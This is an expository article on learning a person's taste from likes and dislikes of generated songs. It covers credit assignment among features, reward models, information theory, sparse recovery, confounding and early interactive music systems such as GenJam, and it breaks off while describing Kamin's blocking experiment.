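# Learning a Person's Taste from Likes and Dislikes: Which Feature Earned the Verdict?

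## From one verdict to many features

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want from the judgements they give. Often the judgement is a single button press. A music service, a chatbot or an image generator presents one output, the person presses like or dislike, and the system uses that response to decide what to present or make next. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products lists such binary ratings, along with rating scales and free text, as ways to collect feedback on each output. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, but it provides very little information, because an output has many properties and the person rates them all at once.

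Here, an item is the whole thing a person judges, a feature is any describable property of it, and a verdict is a press of like or dislike. For example, a listener might ask a song generator for something new, hear a track with a driving rhythm, female vocals and a verse-chorus structure, and press like. People describe generated songs in roughly these terms. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) collected 101,953 songs that users of two text-to-music services, Suno and Udio, made between May and October 2024. The users' style tags covered genre, instruments, mood, voice, tempo and key. Many users also typed section markers into the lyrics, including "verse" (88,270 times) and "chorus" (65,342 times).

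The like has at least these explanations:

- The rhythm earned it, and any singer would have done.
- The voice earned it, and the listener would have liked the same singer over a slow beat.
- The listener likes songs with a chorus that comes back.
- A driving rhythm under a female voice pleases this listener, though neither does much alone.
- Something outside the list earned it, such as the bass sound or one line of the lyrics.
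- The rhythm and the voice were good enough that the listener put up with the structure.
- The listener was out running and the song suited the run.

The press itself doesn't favour one of these over another, but general knowledge about listeners helps a little. In *Vocals in Music Matter* (Demetriou, Jansson and colleagues, 2018), 429 Spotify users in the United States and Canada chose from a list what would make them like or dislike a song, and ranked their choices. Emotion or mood came first, followed by voice, lyrics and beat. Structure came fifth, a rank that chance could have produced. So a learner that knows nothing else has some reason to guess the voice or the rhythm before the structure, but the ranking pools hundreds of people and this listener may differ from them.

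### A simple model of taste

To go further it helps to write the situation down. Let x be a list of numbers describing the item, one per feature, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The song above is x = (1, 1, 1) for driving rhythm, female vocals and verse-chorus structure. Let w be a list of weights, one per feature, for how much each adds to or takes away from the listener's enjoyment. The utility of the song is the sum of the weights of the features it has, written w·x. The listener presses like when

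w·x + noise > t

where t is the listener's threshold and the noise stands for everything that varies from one press to the next. If the noise follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the probability of a like is 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x − t))).

If the weights are 1.5 for the rhythm, 0.5 for the voice and −0.3 for the structure, the utility is 1.7. With a threshold of 1, the person likes the song about 67% of the time. The structure is a tolerated feature because it counts against the song, but the person usually likes the song anyway. Swapping the weights of rhythm and voice doesn't change this probability.

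The sum gives each feature the same value whatever else is in the song, but a feature's effect can depend on the others. Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, had 24 people rate 50 melodies, and used a computer model to score how surprising each melody was and how uncertain a listener would be about what came next. People most liked surprising melodies when they could be fairly sure of the next note, and unsurprising ones when they could not, so a single weight on surprise cannot describe their taste. The melodies were all played one note at a time on a synthetic flute, so the finding covers melodic expectation but not voices or production.

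One fix is to add a feature for each pair, such as "driving rhythm and female vocals together", with its own weight. The model is still a sum, but the number of features grows quickly. Casini and colleagues found 1,193 style tags that occurred at least ten times. Those tags form 711,028 pairs, which is more than the number of likes any listener gives.

The additive model also has no term for the occasion. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes parents who play a children's theme song on repeat and people who fall asleep to ambient noise, and states that the company's systems had treated everything a listener streams as representative of that listener's taste. Mood is even harder to model because it depends partly on the song and partly on the listener. The top category in Demetriou and colleagues' survey, how a song makes people feel, included whether the song matched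 their current mood or activity. In the additive model, occasion and mood either become part of the noise or shift the threshold from day to day.

Even so, the model is useful because it is about the simplest one in which "which feature earned the like?" has a definite answer, and when it fails, we can usually tell which assumption was wrong.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for an outcome among the things that may have produced it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described it in 1961 for games such as chess and checkers. A player finds out who won only at the end, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", as Minsky wrote in a line quoted in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

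Minsky argued that splitting credit equally among decisions, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only where the decisions contribute more or less independently. Minsky's example was a program meant to write other programs. It strung together 64 random instructions, ran them, and after each success made every instruction in the string more likely to appear again in the same place. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as random guessing would have. Minsky concluded that credit has to go to groups of instructions that do a job together, because a single instruction achieves nothing on its own. A song's features may also need to be credited in groups. If a listener likes a driving rhythm only under a certain voice, a learner that credits features one at a time will miss that the listener likes the combination.

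The problem has a temporal and a structural version. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* defines temporal credit assignment as dividing the credit for a sequence of experiences among the actions that may have contributed to it. Structural credit assignment divides the credit for one action's outcome among the action's components. For a song, the temporal problem is to find which moment earned the verdict, perhaps the first chorus or a break two minutes in, and the structural problem is to find which feature earned it.

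Gold and colleagues had volunteers move a joystick while they listened to music, which gave the researchers a liking score for every millisecond. Such a record helps a lot in finding the moment that led to a verdict, but much less in finding the feature, since listeners hear rhythm, voice and production together.

### Reward models, likes and comparisons

A generator needs scores for songs that nobody has heard yet. The usual tool is a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to score new items. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1, describes a common use. The chatbot produces several candidate replies, the reward model scores each one, and the developers keep the best for further training if its score is above a preset threshold.

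Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of likes. The person sees two items, A and B, and picks one. The standard assumption about such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of A and B. Equal utilities give even odds, a lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate model of this kind for each user, adjusting it until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

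The formula is the one for a like, with the rival item's utility in place of the threshold. It depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) therefore requires the scores to sum to zero, which gives them definite values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that nobody should read a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. A listener who prefers song A to song B may dislike both. A like, noise aside, shows that the song is above the listener's own threshold, but not how far above.

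Comparisons compensate by making credit assignment easier. Under the additive model, the gap u(A) − u(B) depends only on the features in which the two songs differ. If both songs have female vocals, the weight on female vocals drops out and cannot explain the choice. A single like, by contrast, rules out none of the song's features.

Developers can also turn scores into verdicts. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) labels generated images as desirable if they score at or above a cut-off, typically the median score, and undesirable otherwise. A median cut-off makes about half the images desirable, however high or low the scores are. There is no reason to expect a real listener's threshold to be the median, and plenty of listeners would reject nine generated songs in ten.

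### Predicting, explaining and choosing

How a learner should use verdicts depends on whether the goal is to predict the next verdict, explain the last one, or choose what to generate next. These goals are easy to confuse because a learner with the listener's true weights would do well at all three.

Suppose a listener cares only about rhythm. A driving rhythm has weight 2, female vocals have weight 0, the threshold is 1 and there is no noise. The generator gives every driving song a female singer and every slow song a male one. After ten songs of each kind, the listener has liked all the driving songs and disliked all the slow ones. Now suppose the learner has the weights reversed, with 2 for female vocals and 0 for a driving rhythm.

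| Song | Listener's utility | Actual verdict | Learner's estimate | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving rhythm, female voice | 2 | like | 2 | like |
| Slow rhythm, male voice | 0 | dislike | 0 | dislike |
| Driving rhythm, male voice | 2 | like | 0 | dislike |
| Slow rhythm, female voice | 0 | dislike | 2 | like |

The learner matches all twenty verdicts, and it will keep predicting perfectly as long as the generator keeps pairing the voice with what the person actually likes. But its explanation is always wrong, because the voice is a spurious feature, one that accompanies the likes without causing them. The error won't show until someone acts on the explanation, for example by generating a slow ballad with a female singer.

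*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to predict when people want AI help with drafting an email. Combinations of features made up 61.7% of the model's importance scores, but the model was about as accurate without them (59.7%) as with them (59.5%). Importance scores describe how a model makes its predictions, which may differ from how a person forms the preference.

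A model can learn to generate what a person likes even when it fails to predict or explain that person's verdicts. In *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences*, Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues (2026) had a large language model compose short pieces for 16 simulated raters, each a fixed scoring rule such as "the melody should rise" or "150 beats per minute". In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote three hypotheses about how to please the rater or learn its rule, composed a piece from each, and received a ranking of the three new pieces and the best earlier one. Every five rounds, it also wrote a description of the rater's supposed criteria. In one run, the model fully met its target, a melody that rises throughout, although none of its descriptions mentioned rising. When the researchers reran rounds 6 to 10 of every run with the descriptions deleted, scores rose by nearly the same amount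 as before, with an average difference of 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

They then ran a test with five of the raters and unfamiliar music. The model's average accuracy at predicting which of two pieces a rater would prefer ranged from 46% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. The model did better at composing. For four of the five raters, the pieces it wrote with the descriptions and the ranking history in its prompt scored higher than pieces written with no information about the rater.

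The experiment does little to recommend the method. Over all 480 runs, the system closed about 52% of the gap to a perfect score, while generating 60 varied pieces with no feedback and keeping the best closed about 62%. The raters were also fixed rules, which are much simpler than a person's taste. But the experiment is good evidence that the goals are distinct, because the researchers knew each rater's true criterion and could check the explanations against it, which is impossible with a human listener.

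### What changes when the songs are generated

A recommender picks from existing songs, whose features come bundled together. Before running their survey, Demetriou and colleagues tried to measure the importance of the voice from playlist titles and search queries. They could not separate it from genre and mood, since a genre often implies a way of singing. A generator can vary these features separately. A user can repeat a request with "male vocalist" in place of "female vocalist", and can produce each of the two lower rows of the table, which would expose the learner's mistake at once, with a single request.

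The control is imperfect. Casini and colleagues note that long strings of instructions in the lyrics box seem to have no effect, and that the singer sometimes sings them. Udio also replaced artists' names with several generic descriptors, which varied. In one case it replaced Adele with female vocalist, pop soul, passion and sadness, among other descriptors, so the request again combined several features.

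A generator can also build the learner's guess into the next song, as the My Taste tool described in Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026) does with a user's usual genres and moods. Recommenders also influence what people hear, but they choose among songs that other people made for other reasons. If the guess is "female vocals", the next ten songs all have female vocals. The listener likes the ones with a good rhythm, and each like seems to confirm the guess.

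A wrong guess can still raise the score. In one of Hidaka and colleagues' runs, the model set out to try repetition and dotted rhythms, and the piece it wrote happened to contain a long rising line. The rater's rule rewarded rising melodies, and the score went from 50.3 to 92.6 in one round. Anyone going by the hypothesis would have credited the dotted rhythms. After more trial and error, the model concluded that it should preserve one particular sequence of notes, C D E F G A B c. That sequence rises, but preserving it is a much narrower rule than the rater's.

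## What a single like can and cannot settle

Counting a listener's possible tastes shows how far one like narrows them down. The count is simplest in a stricter model than the weighted sum, where every feature is either essential or irrelevant. Each song is described by ten features, each present or absent. For each feature, the listener requires its presence, requires its absence, or doesn't care, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible tastes. The listener likes any song that meets every requirement, dislikes all others, and records every verdict correctly.

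Suppose the listener likes the first song. The listener cannot have required the opposite of any of its features, so each feature is either required or irrelevant, and 2^10 = 1,024 tastes remain. The like eliminates more than 98% of the possible tastes but doesn't establish that any particular feature mattered. The listener requires the driving rhythm in half of the remaining tastes and is indifferent to it in the other half, and the same goes for the other nine features. If all the tastes were equally likely at the start, the chance that the listener cares about rhythm has fallen from two in three to one in two.

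A second like narrows the possible tastes further. Suppose the second song matches the first on five features and differs on the other five. The listener liked both songs, so none of the five features that differ can matter. Any of the five shared features might still matter, which leaves 2^5 = 32 possible tastes.

### How much information a verdict carries

A verdict takes one bit to store, but how much a learner gains from it depends on how unlikely it was. Claude Shannon defined the information in an outcome of probability p as log2(1/p) bits (MIT OpenCourseWare). If the 59,049 tastes are equally likely, the first song has a 1.7% chance of a like, so a like carries 5.85 bits. A dislike would eliminate only 1,024 tastes and carry 0.025 bits.

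A rare like can therefore be worth several bits, but the average verdict cannot be worth more than one. The average weights each outcome by its probability:

p·log2(1/p) + (1 − p)·log2(1/(1 − p))

The average information peaks at 1 bit when p is 1/2. For the first song it is only 0.13 bits, because the informative outcome almost never happens. The University of Liège teaches this with two games. In the first, a player looks for a submarine in a grid of 64 squares. A hit on the first shot gives 6 bits and a miss gives about 0.02. In the second, a player finds a number from 0 to 63 by repeatedly halving the range, and each of the six answers gives 1 bit.

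The choice of a second song involves the same gamble. Once the first like has left 1,024 tastes, the outcome depends on how many features the second song changes:

| Features changed | Chance of a like | Tastes left after a like | Tastes left after a dislike | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 512 | 512 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 256 | 768 | 0.81 bits |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 992 | 0.20 bits |
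| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 | 0.01 bits |

We learn the most on average by changing one feature, which is the idea behind designed sets of songs. We learn little by playing only songs the person will almost certainly like. If every song has a 95% chance of a like, the average verdict carries 0.29 bits.

A like is weaker evidence if the listener sometimes slips, especially when likes are rare. Suppose the listener presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Most songs fail to meet the listener's requirements, so most likes are slips, and after one like the chance that the first song really meets the requirements is only about 14%. This figure assumes that all 59,049 tastes are equally likely, which makes the listener very picky, with six or seven requirements on average. A listener who is easier to please would produce more genuine likes, but each would carry less information.

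### Why a dislike is harder to interpret

In the strict model, a like means the song met all of the listener's requirements. A dislike means it failed to meet at least one, and the learner cannot tell which one or how many.

Group testing has the same asymmetry. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the method to the 1940s, when the US Army had to screen many conscripts for syphilis. Robert Dorfman proposed testing mixed blood from many soldiers. A negative result clears every soldier in the pool, while a positive one means only that at least one of them is infected.

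The strict model of taste is a case of group testing. Ten features allow 20 possible requirements, because the listener may insist on either version of each. Every song breaks exactly ten of these requirements, which form the pool being tested. A like means the listener holds none of them, and a dislike means the listener holds at least one. A dislike identifies a requirement only if earlier likes have ruled out the other nine.

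*The capacity of Bernoulli nonadaptive group testing* (2015) describes a simple rule for reading such results, which is to clear everyone who appeared in a negative pool and assume that everyone else is infected. The rule never misses an infection, but it may add many false ones. After one liked song, the rule would imply that the listener requires all ten of the song's values, and a generator that followed it would make much the same song again.

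In practice, a person may like a song while only tolerating some of its features. The like is then evidence in favour of the song as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a dislike of individual features.

### When only a few features matter

Ten features are too few to describe a song, and the number of possible tastes grows quickly as features are added. This number sets a lower limit on how many verdicts a learner needs. V verdicts can form at most 2^V different sequences of likes and dislikes, and the learner can't distinguish two tastes that produce the same sequence, so 2^V must be at least as large as the number of possible tastes. For 50 features with three options each, the learner needs at least 80 verdicts.

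The limit is much lower if the taste is sparse, meaning only a few features matter. If a listener cares about exactly three of the 50 features and likes or dislikes each one, there are 19,600 ways to pick the three and 8 ways to assign likes and dislikes, which makes 156,800 possible tastes. Seventeen verdicts can distinguish at most 131,072 tastes and 18 can distinguish at most 262,144, so the learner needs at least 18.

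Adding irrelevant features raises this limit slowly. With the 1,193 style tags that Casini and colleagues found in requests for generated songs, identifying three relevant tags takes at least 32 verdicts. Treating every pair of tags as a separate feature adds 711,028 candidates but raises the limit only to 59. So a listener's taste for combinations may still be learnable if they have only a few such tastes.

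These are minimums, and a real learner will need more. The count assumes that a like and a dislike are equally likely. If a listener likes one song in ten, the average verdict carries 0.47 bits, and the minimum for three features out of 50 rises from 18 verdicts to about 37. The count also covers only which features matter and in which direction, not how much each one matters.

One-bit compressed sensing studies how close a practical method can get. Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from few measurements by assuming that most of the signal's entries are zero. *1-Bit compressive sensing* (Boufounos and Baraniuk, 2008) introduced the version that keeps only the sign of each measurement, plus or minus. For a listener, the signal is the list of weights w, each song is a measurement, and the verdict is the measurement's sign.

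Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, proved that if s out of n weights are nonzero, a number of verdicts proportional to s·log²(n/s) is enough to estimate their relative sizes to any chosen accuracy. With the overall scale held fixed, their method picks the list of weights that fits every verdict and has the smallest sum of absolute values. This choice favours lists with few large entries and can be computed efficiently. In *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012), they reduced the requirement to about s·log(n/s) and showed that a similar method works even when chance flips each verdict almost half the time, though it needs more verdicts as the noise increases.

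Comparisons between two items behave similarly. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) showed in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that with d features and n comparisons, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to d/n in general, but to (k/n)·log(d/k) if only k features matter. Searching every possible set of k features achieves the second rate, but takes far too long when d is large. A method that penalises large weights comes close to that rate under some conditions on the data.

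### How sparse are people's tastes?

All of these savings depend on people caring about few features. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, tested this by surveying 30 people. They showed participants sets of cars, houses and basketball players, described by 57, 33 and 104 attributes respectively, and asked which attributes they considered when comparing them. More than 80% considered five or fewer. For cars, 12 of the 30 considered exactly three, and the most popular attributes were fuel economy, model year and engine displacement.

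This is weak support for sparse taste in music. The participants reported which attributes they used, and people can be wrong about what drives their choices. The attributes were also separate, labelled facts that a reader can skip, whereas a listener can't skip the drums in the same way and may respond to a vocal effect without having a name for it. Liao and colleagues also cite a study by Schaupp and Bélanger in which the top five attributes made up 84.2% of the total importance. The rest made up about 16%, so a taste can be concentrated on a few features while the others still matter.

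Plan and Vershynin's results also cover weights that are only approximately sparse, and relaxing the sparsity assumption a little doesn't require many more verdicts. If five features matter instead of three, the minimum for 50 features rises from 18 verdicts to 27. The assumption would fail badly for a listener whose taste consists of many small preferences that add up. The learner would then again need verdicts in proportion to the number of features.

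### How much each feature counts

Even with unlimited verdicts, a learner may not be able to determine the size of the weights. Without noise, the listener presses like when w·x > t, so doubling all the weights and the threshold leaves every verdict unchanged. When the threshold is zero, doubling the weights alone has the same result, and Plan and Vershynin found that signs carry no information about overall size in this case.

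*One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (Knudson, Saab and Ward, 2014) showed that the overall size of the weights can be recovered if each measurement includes a known offset. An engineer can set a sensor's offset, but nobody can look up a listener's threshold. A learner can define the threshold as 1 and express the weights as multiples of it, which is good enough for predicting verdicts but not for telling whether one listener feels more strongly than another.

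Noise can help a learner tell listeners apart. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) compares its effect to dithering, the deliberate addition of noise before rounding a signal. The earlier song, with a utility of 1.7 and a threshold of 1, got a like 67% of the time. For a second listener with both numbers doubled and the same noise, the rate would be 80%. A learner could detect this difference over many presses on songs with the same features, whereas without noise both listeners would like every such song.

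The learner has to know the noise to estimate the size of the weights. Plan and Vershynin point out that if the form of the noise is unknown, the two can be impossible to separate. For example, doubling a listener's weights, threshold and noise leaves the like rate at 67%.

Binary features cause another difficulty. Plan and Vershynin's main guarantees are for measurements with continuous random values, and they give an example of how on-off features can break these guarantees. Suppose each feature is coded as +1 or −1 and the threshold is zero. One listener has a weight of 1 on rhythm and none on anything else. Another has the same weight on rhythm and a weight of 1/2 on female vocals. For the second listener, the utility of a song is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5, and its sign depends only on the rhythm. The two listeners give the same verdict on every possible song, so no number of noise-free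 verdicts can reveal the second listener's mild preference for a female voice. With logistic noise the preference shows up, because the second listener likes driving songs 82% of the time with a female voice and 62% without.

### Conditions for separating features

So far the songs have varied freely. In practice, a learner gets whatever songs a service happened to play, and these may not allow any conclusion about causes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which a learner can draw such conclusions. They consider people who write a prompt to a chatbot and choose between two responses, but the conditions also apply to likes for songs.

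**Consistency** means that the recorded verdict is the one the person would give to that item. It fails, for example, if a listener presses like just after the track changes and the service records the like for the wrong song.

**No confounding.** Nothing unrecorded affects both which items a person gets and how the person judges them.

**Positivity** requires that every possible item has some chance of coming up. If these first three conditions hold, an item's average verdict in the data equals the average verdict it would get if it were deliberately given to people. But positivity as it stands is useless for songs, because nearly every generated song is new, so two weaker conditions replace it.

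**Latent sufficiency** means that some shorter description of the items contains everything that affects the judgement. It fails if the description includes rhythm and voice but the listener was responding to the bass. The learner will then attribute the bass's effect to whichever listed features tend to accompany it.

**Latent positivity.** Every combination of the features in that description has some chance of coming up.

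With these two conditions in place of positivity, a learner can predict the verdict on an unheard song by averaging the verdicts on songs with the same features. Three features have eight combinations, but 50 have about 10^15, too many for any listener to cover. According to the paper, the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. If the additive model holds, for example, a learner doesn't need every combination, as long as the features vary separately enough to distinguish their weights.

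Features that always occur together can never be separated, even in the additive model. Let x1 be 1 for a driving rhythm and x2 be 1 for female vocals. If the two always match, then

w1·x1 + w2·x2 = (w1 + w2)·x1

Only the sum of the weights affects the verdicts, so the learner with the reversed weights in the earlier example matched all twenty. Weights of 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, would have matched them too. A million more likes would pin down the sum very precisely but wouldn't show how to divide it. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues' guarantee, which limits the error in the predicted utility gaps between the items that people compared, because a learner can get all those gaps right and still divide the sum wrongly.

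If the features usually but not always occur together, more data helps, but it may take a lot. In ordinary linear regression with two features, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the data needed to estimate one weight to a given precision by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is about 1.6 for a correlation of 0.6, 5.3 for 0.9 and 50 for 0.99.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on reward models. They took chatbot responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated a judge who gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and following instructions 3/4. The reward models were trained on the responses and the judge's choices but not the scores. On new responses like those in its training data, a model predicted 69.3% of choices when the two qualities were uncorrelated in training and 67.6% when their correlation was 0.9. The gap was wider on responses where the qualities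 were negatively correlated, with accuracies of 64.5% and 57.8%. A training correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 found across the full dataset, also lowered accuracy on these responses, to 59.7%. A developer who tested only on familiar kinds of responses would have seen little of this loss.

### When people write their own requests

A generator usually works from the listener's typed request, which threatens the condition of no confounding because the listener's purpose affects both the request and the verdict. Suppose a listener asks for fast songs when running and slow ones when going to sleep, and likes 80% of each. The service has no record of the purpose, only the same like rate for fast and slow songs, so a learner that pools them estimates that tempo doesn't matter to this person. But the same person might like only 20% of slow songs on a run and 20% of fast songs at bedtime, and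 tempo could be the most important feature on both occasions.

Recording the purpose only partly solves this problem. The data would then show that the person likes fast songs on runs, but would still include no verdicts on slow songs during runs for comparison. The latent positivity condition now has to hold separately for each purpose.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this situation with a dataset of conversations in which some prompts asked for help and others tried to provoke harmful replies. They used partly synthetic labels to simulate users who judged replies by either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often a user's criterion matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, all three reward models did well on familiar pairings. On mismatched pairings, such as a user who valued helpfulness judging replies to a harmful prompt, accuracy was just below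 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Accuracy on the mismatched cases improved as the training data included more of them. The best of the three models had an extra training objective that discouraged it from using the type of prompt as a shortcut, and it did especially well when aims and prompts usually matched. But even this model failed when aims and prompts always matched. The models also received each user's aim as an input, which a music service doesn't have. The researchers suggest that developers could infer aims from users' stated reasons or histories, and they recommend deliberately varying features rather than collecting whatever data comes in.

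### Songs a person chose and songs a machine served

People often learn a lot from a few examples. In lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 all fit a hidden rule. All four are even, but most people would guess "powers of two", because if the rule were "even numbers", drawing only powers of two would be a suspicious coincidence.

Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, formalized this intuition as the size principle. If someone draws n examples at random from the set that a rule covers, each rule that fits them has a likelihood of 1/|h|^n, where |h| is the size of the set. There are 50 even numbers from 2 to 100, but only six powers of two. Four examples that fit both rules therefore favour the narrower one by a factor of (50/6)^4, or about 4,800.

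Tenenbaum tested the size principle on six people. They saw dots on a screen, were told that the dots were random examples of healthy insulin and cholesterol levels, and guessed the rectangle the dots came from. People drew rectangles that extended further beyond the dots when the dots were spread out, and less far when there were many dots. A model with the size principle reproduced both patterns, while a model without it predicted that the number and spread of the dots would make no difference.

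The principle would be very useful for learning taste from likes alone. Suppose a listener picks four favourite songs from a large library, and all four have a driving rhythm and a female singer. The listener might like any driving song, or only driving songs with a female singer. If half of the driving songs in the library have female singers, the second taste covers half as many songs, so the four examples favour it by a factor of 2^4, or 16 to 1.

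Now suppose a machine generated the four songs and the listener pressed like on each. Either taste would have led to four likes, so the verdicts favour neither. The lack of male singers reflects only the machine's choices. Tenenbaum makes this exception himself. When the learner or a random process picks the items and someone else labels them, he gives every rule that fits the labels the same likelihood of 1. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, call this case weak sampling and the earlier one strong sampling, and describe the two as extremes.

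Many real likes fall in between. A listener who types "female vocals" has chosen that feature, while the machine has chosen the bass line, so the typed words are evidence about the listener in a way that the bass line is not. A service could also play driving songs with male and female singers at random. If the listener liked only those with female singers, their dislikes of the others would reveal the preference directly. Even if the service kept only the likes, the absence of male singers among them would still be evidence of the preference, because the learner would have the information that the listener had heard male singers too.

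## Rules for dividing credit among features

The learner needs a rule for turning each verdict into credit for particular features, whoever picks the songs. Computer musicians, psychologists, statisticians and game theorists have used different rules. The examples below apply four of these rules to the song from earlier, which has a driving rhythm, female vocals and a verse-chorus structure.

### Credit everything present

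The simplest rule adds a point to every feature of a liked song and takes a point from every feature of a disliked one. After one like, the rhythm, the voice and the structure each have a score of 1.

GenJam, a program that improvises jazz solos, learns from a listener's verdicts. John Biles, a trumpet player, developed it in 1994 to perform with. *Life with GenJam* (Biles, 1999) explains that the program stores 64 measures of melody and 48 phrases, each a list of four measures. As a solo plays, the listener types g for good or b for bad. Each g adds one to the fitness of both the measure and the phrase that are playing, and each b subtracts one. GenJam then draws measures or phrases in groups of four, breeds the two fittest, and replaces the other two with their offspring.

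People take time to react, so GenJam credits a key pressed in the first half of a measure to the previous measure. Biles chose this delay by planting quotations from well-known tunes among random measures, asking mentors to press g when they recognised one, and checking where the presses landed. He also tried to collect separate verdicts on phrases, using capital letters, and measures, using lowercase letters, but this failed because mentors couldn't decide fast enough which level their opinion applied to.

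The rule can still separate good measures from bad ones because the same measure appears in different phrases. The 48 phrases have 192 slots for 64 measures, so each measure fills three slots on average. In an example from Biles, a phrase with a fitness of 25 contains measures with scores of 7, 26, −9 and 18. The third measure did badly even though the phrase did well.

The rule can work for songs too, if the features vary independently. Suppose the listener from earlier, whose weights are in the first row of the table, hears 100 songs, and each feature has an even chance of appearing in each song. The expected scores are:

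| | Driving rhythm | Female vocals | Verse-chorus structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Score if the threshold is 1 | +14 | +2 | −6 |
| Score if the threshold is −1 | +43 | +37 | +32 |

The scores rank the features correctly in both cases. But the listener with the lower threshold likes most songs, so every feature gains points, even verse-chorus structure, which counts against a song. Comparing how often the listener likes songs with and without each feature would correct this. That listener likes 82% of songs with a verse-chorus structure and 86% of songs without one. If two features always occur together, they gain and lose the same points, and nothing corrects the scores.

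It is also hard to tell how much of GenJam's improvement came from the verdicts. At a technology fair, one musician told Biles that GenJam was starting to play the way he liked, but that he wasn't convinced his feedback was the reason. Biles had tested this in 1994 by running GenJam for dozens of generations with no feedback, and the solos barely improved. When he repeated the test about five years later, with better methods for creating and altering melodies, the untrained soloists sounded good, though they seldom produced the "really nice moments" of well-trained ones. Mentors who deliberately rewarded bad playing also got steadily worse solos. These tests were informal, but they suggest that feedback affected the solos and that much of their quality came from the generator.

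### Replacing the mentor

Listening to every measure is slow. In *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) therefore trained a neural network on data from populations that mentors had already scored, intending it to supplement the mentor's judgement, much as a reward model does now. The attempt failed, and Fernández and Vico (2014) report in *AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition* that the networks could not generalise from the human evaluations.

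In *Evolutionary Music*, a tutorial on the field, Biles (2004) gives three reasons why neural networks seldom work as judges of music: they seldom generalise, their input features miss the essence of the music, and they ignore context. The second problem is the failure of latent sufficiency described earlier, where the learner's description of a song leaves out what the listener responds to. Context matters because a measure can sound good after one measure and bad after another, and a single fitness score can't record both.

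GenJam's scores may also have been hard to learn from. Some mentors typed a letter on every beat and others once every several measures, so equally good measures could get very different scores. Breeding only requires the better measure to score higher, whether by one point or by thirty, but a network trained to predict the scores themselves would have to account for these differences.

### When one verdict goes to every component

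Crediting every feature is much riskier when a single fault can cause a dislike. Falke and Lehnen (2021), in *Feedback Attribution for Counterfactual Bandit Learning in Multi-Domain Spoken Language Understanding*, studied this in voice assistants. One component identifies a spoken request's general subject, another identifies what the person wants done, and a third labels details such as dates and places. If the person answers "no, not an alarm", the reply shows that something went wrong but not which component was at fault.

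The researchers trained a starting model on 5% of a public dataset and simulated feedback on the rest. An interpretation got +1 if every part was correct and −1 if any part was wrong. They then continued training with several ways of using this feedback:

| Use of the feedback | Requests interpreted fully correctly |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.9% |
| Give the overall verdict to every component | 49.6% |
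| Discard all negative feedback | 78.1% |
| Estimate each component's share of the blame | 77.5% |
| Give each component its true verdict | 89.1% |

Training every component on the overall verdict was worse than not training at all. The starting model identified the subject of a request correctly 97.5% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76.7% after training because the training kept penalizing the component that identifies the subject for other components' mistakes.

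For the estimate in the fourth row, Falke and Lehnen trained another model to predict the overall feedback, then calculated how its prediction would change if one component had given a different answer and the others had stayed the same. This worked about as well as ignoring the negative feedback. With feedback on five sampled interpretations of each request, instead of only the system's top choice, both methods improved, and they performed almost equally well on a second dataset.

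In this experiment, only negative feedback had to be divided among the parts, because positive feedback meant that every part was right. In the strict model of taste, a like also means that every feature is right. But a real listener may like a song with a feature they merely tolerate, so a learner that discards dislikes and credits every feature of the liked songs will still credit some features wrongly.

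### Credit by surprise

Another approach gives credit only when the verdict differs from what the learner expected. It comes from experiments on how animals learn which signals predict an event.

In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired signals with electric shocks. A frightened rat presses less, so Kamin measured fear by how much a signal reduced the pressing. One group heard a noise before a shock 16 times, then received eight more shocks, each following the noise and a light together. A second group received only the eight shocks that followed both signals. When Kamin later showed the light alone, the second group almost stopped pressing, while the first carried on nearly as normal, an effect he called blocking. Both groups had seen the light before a shock equally often, but the first group already expected the shock from the noise.

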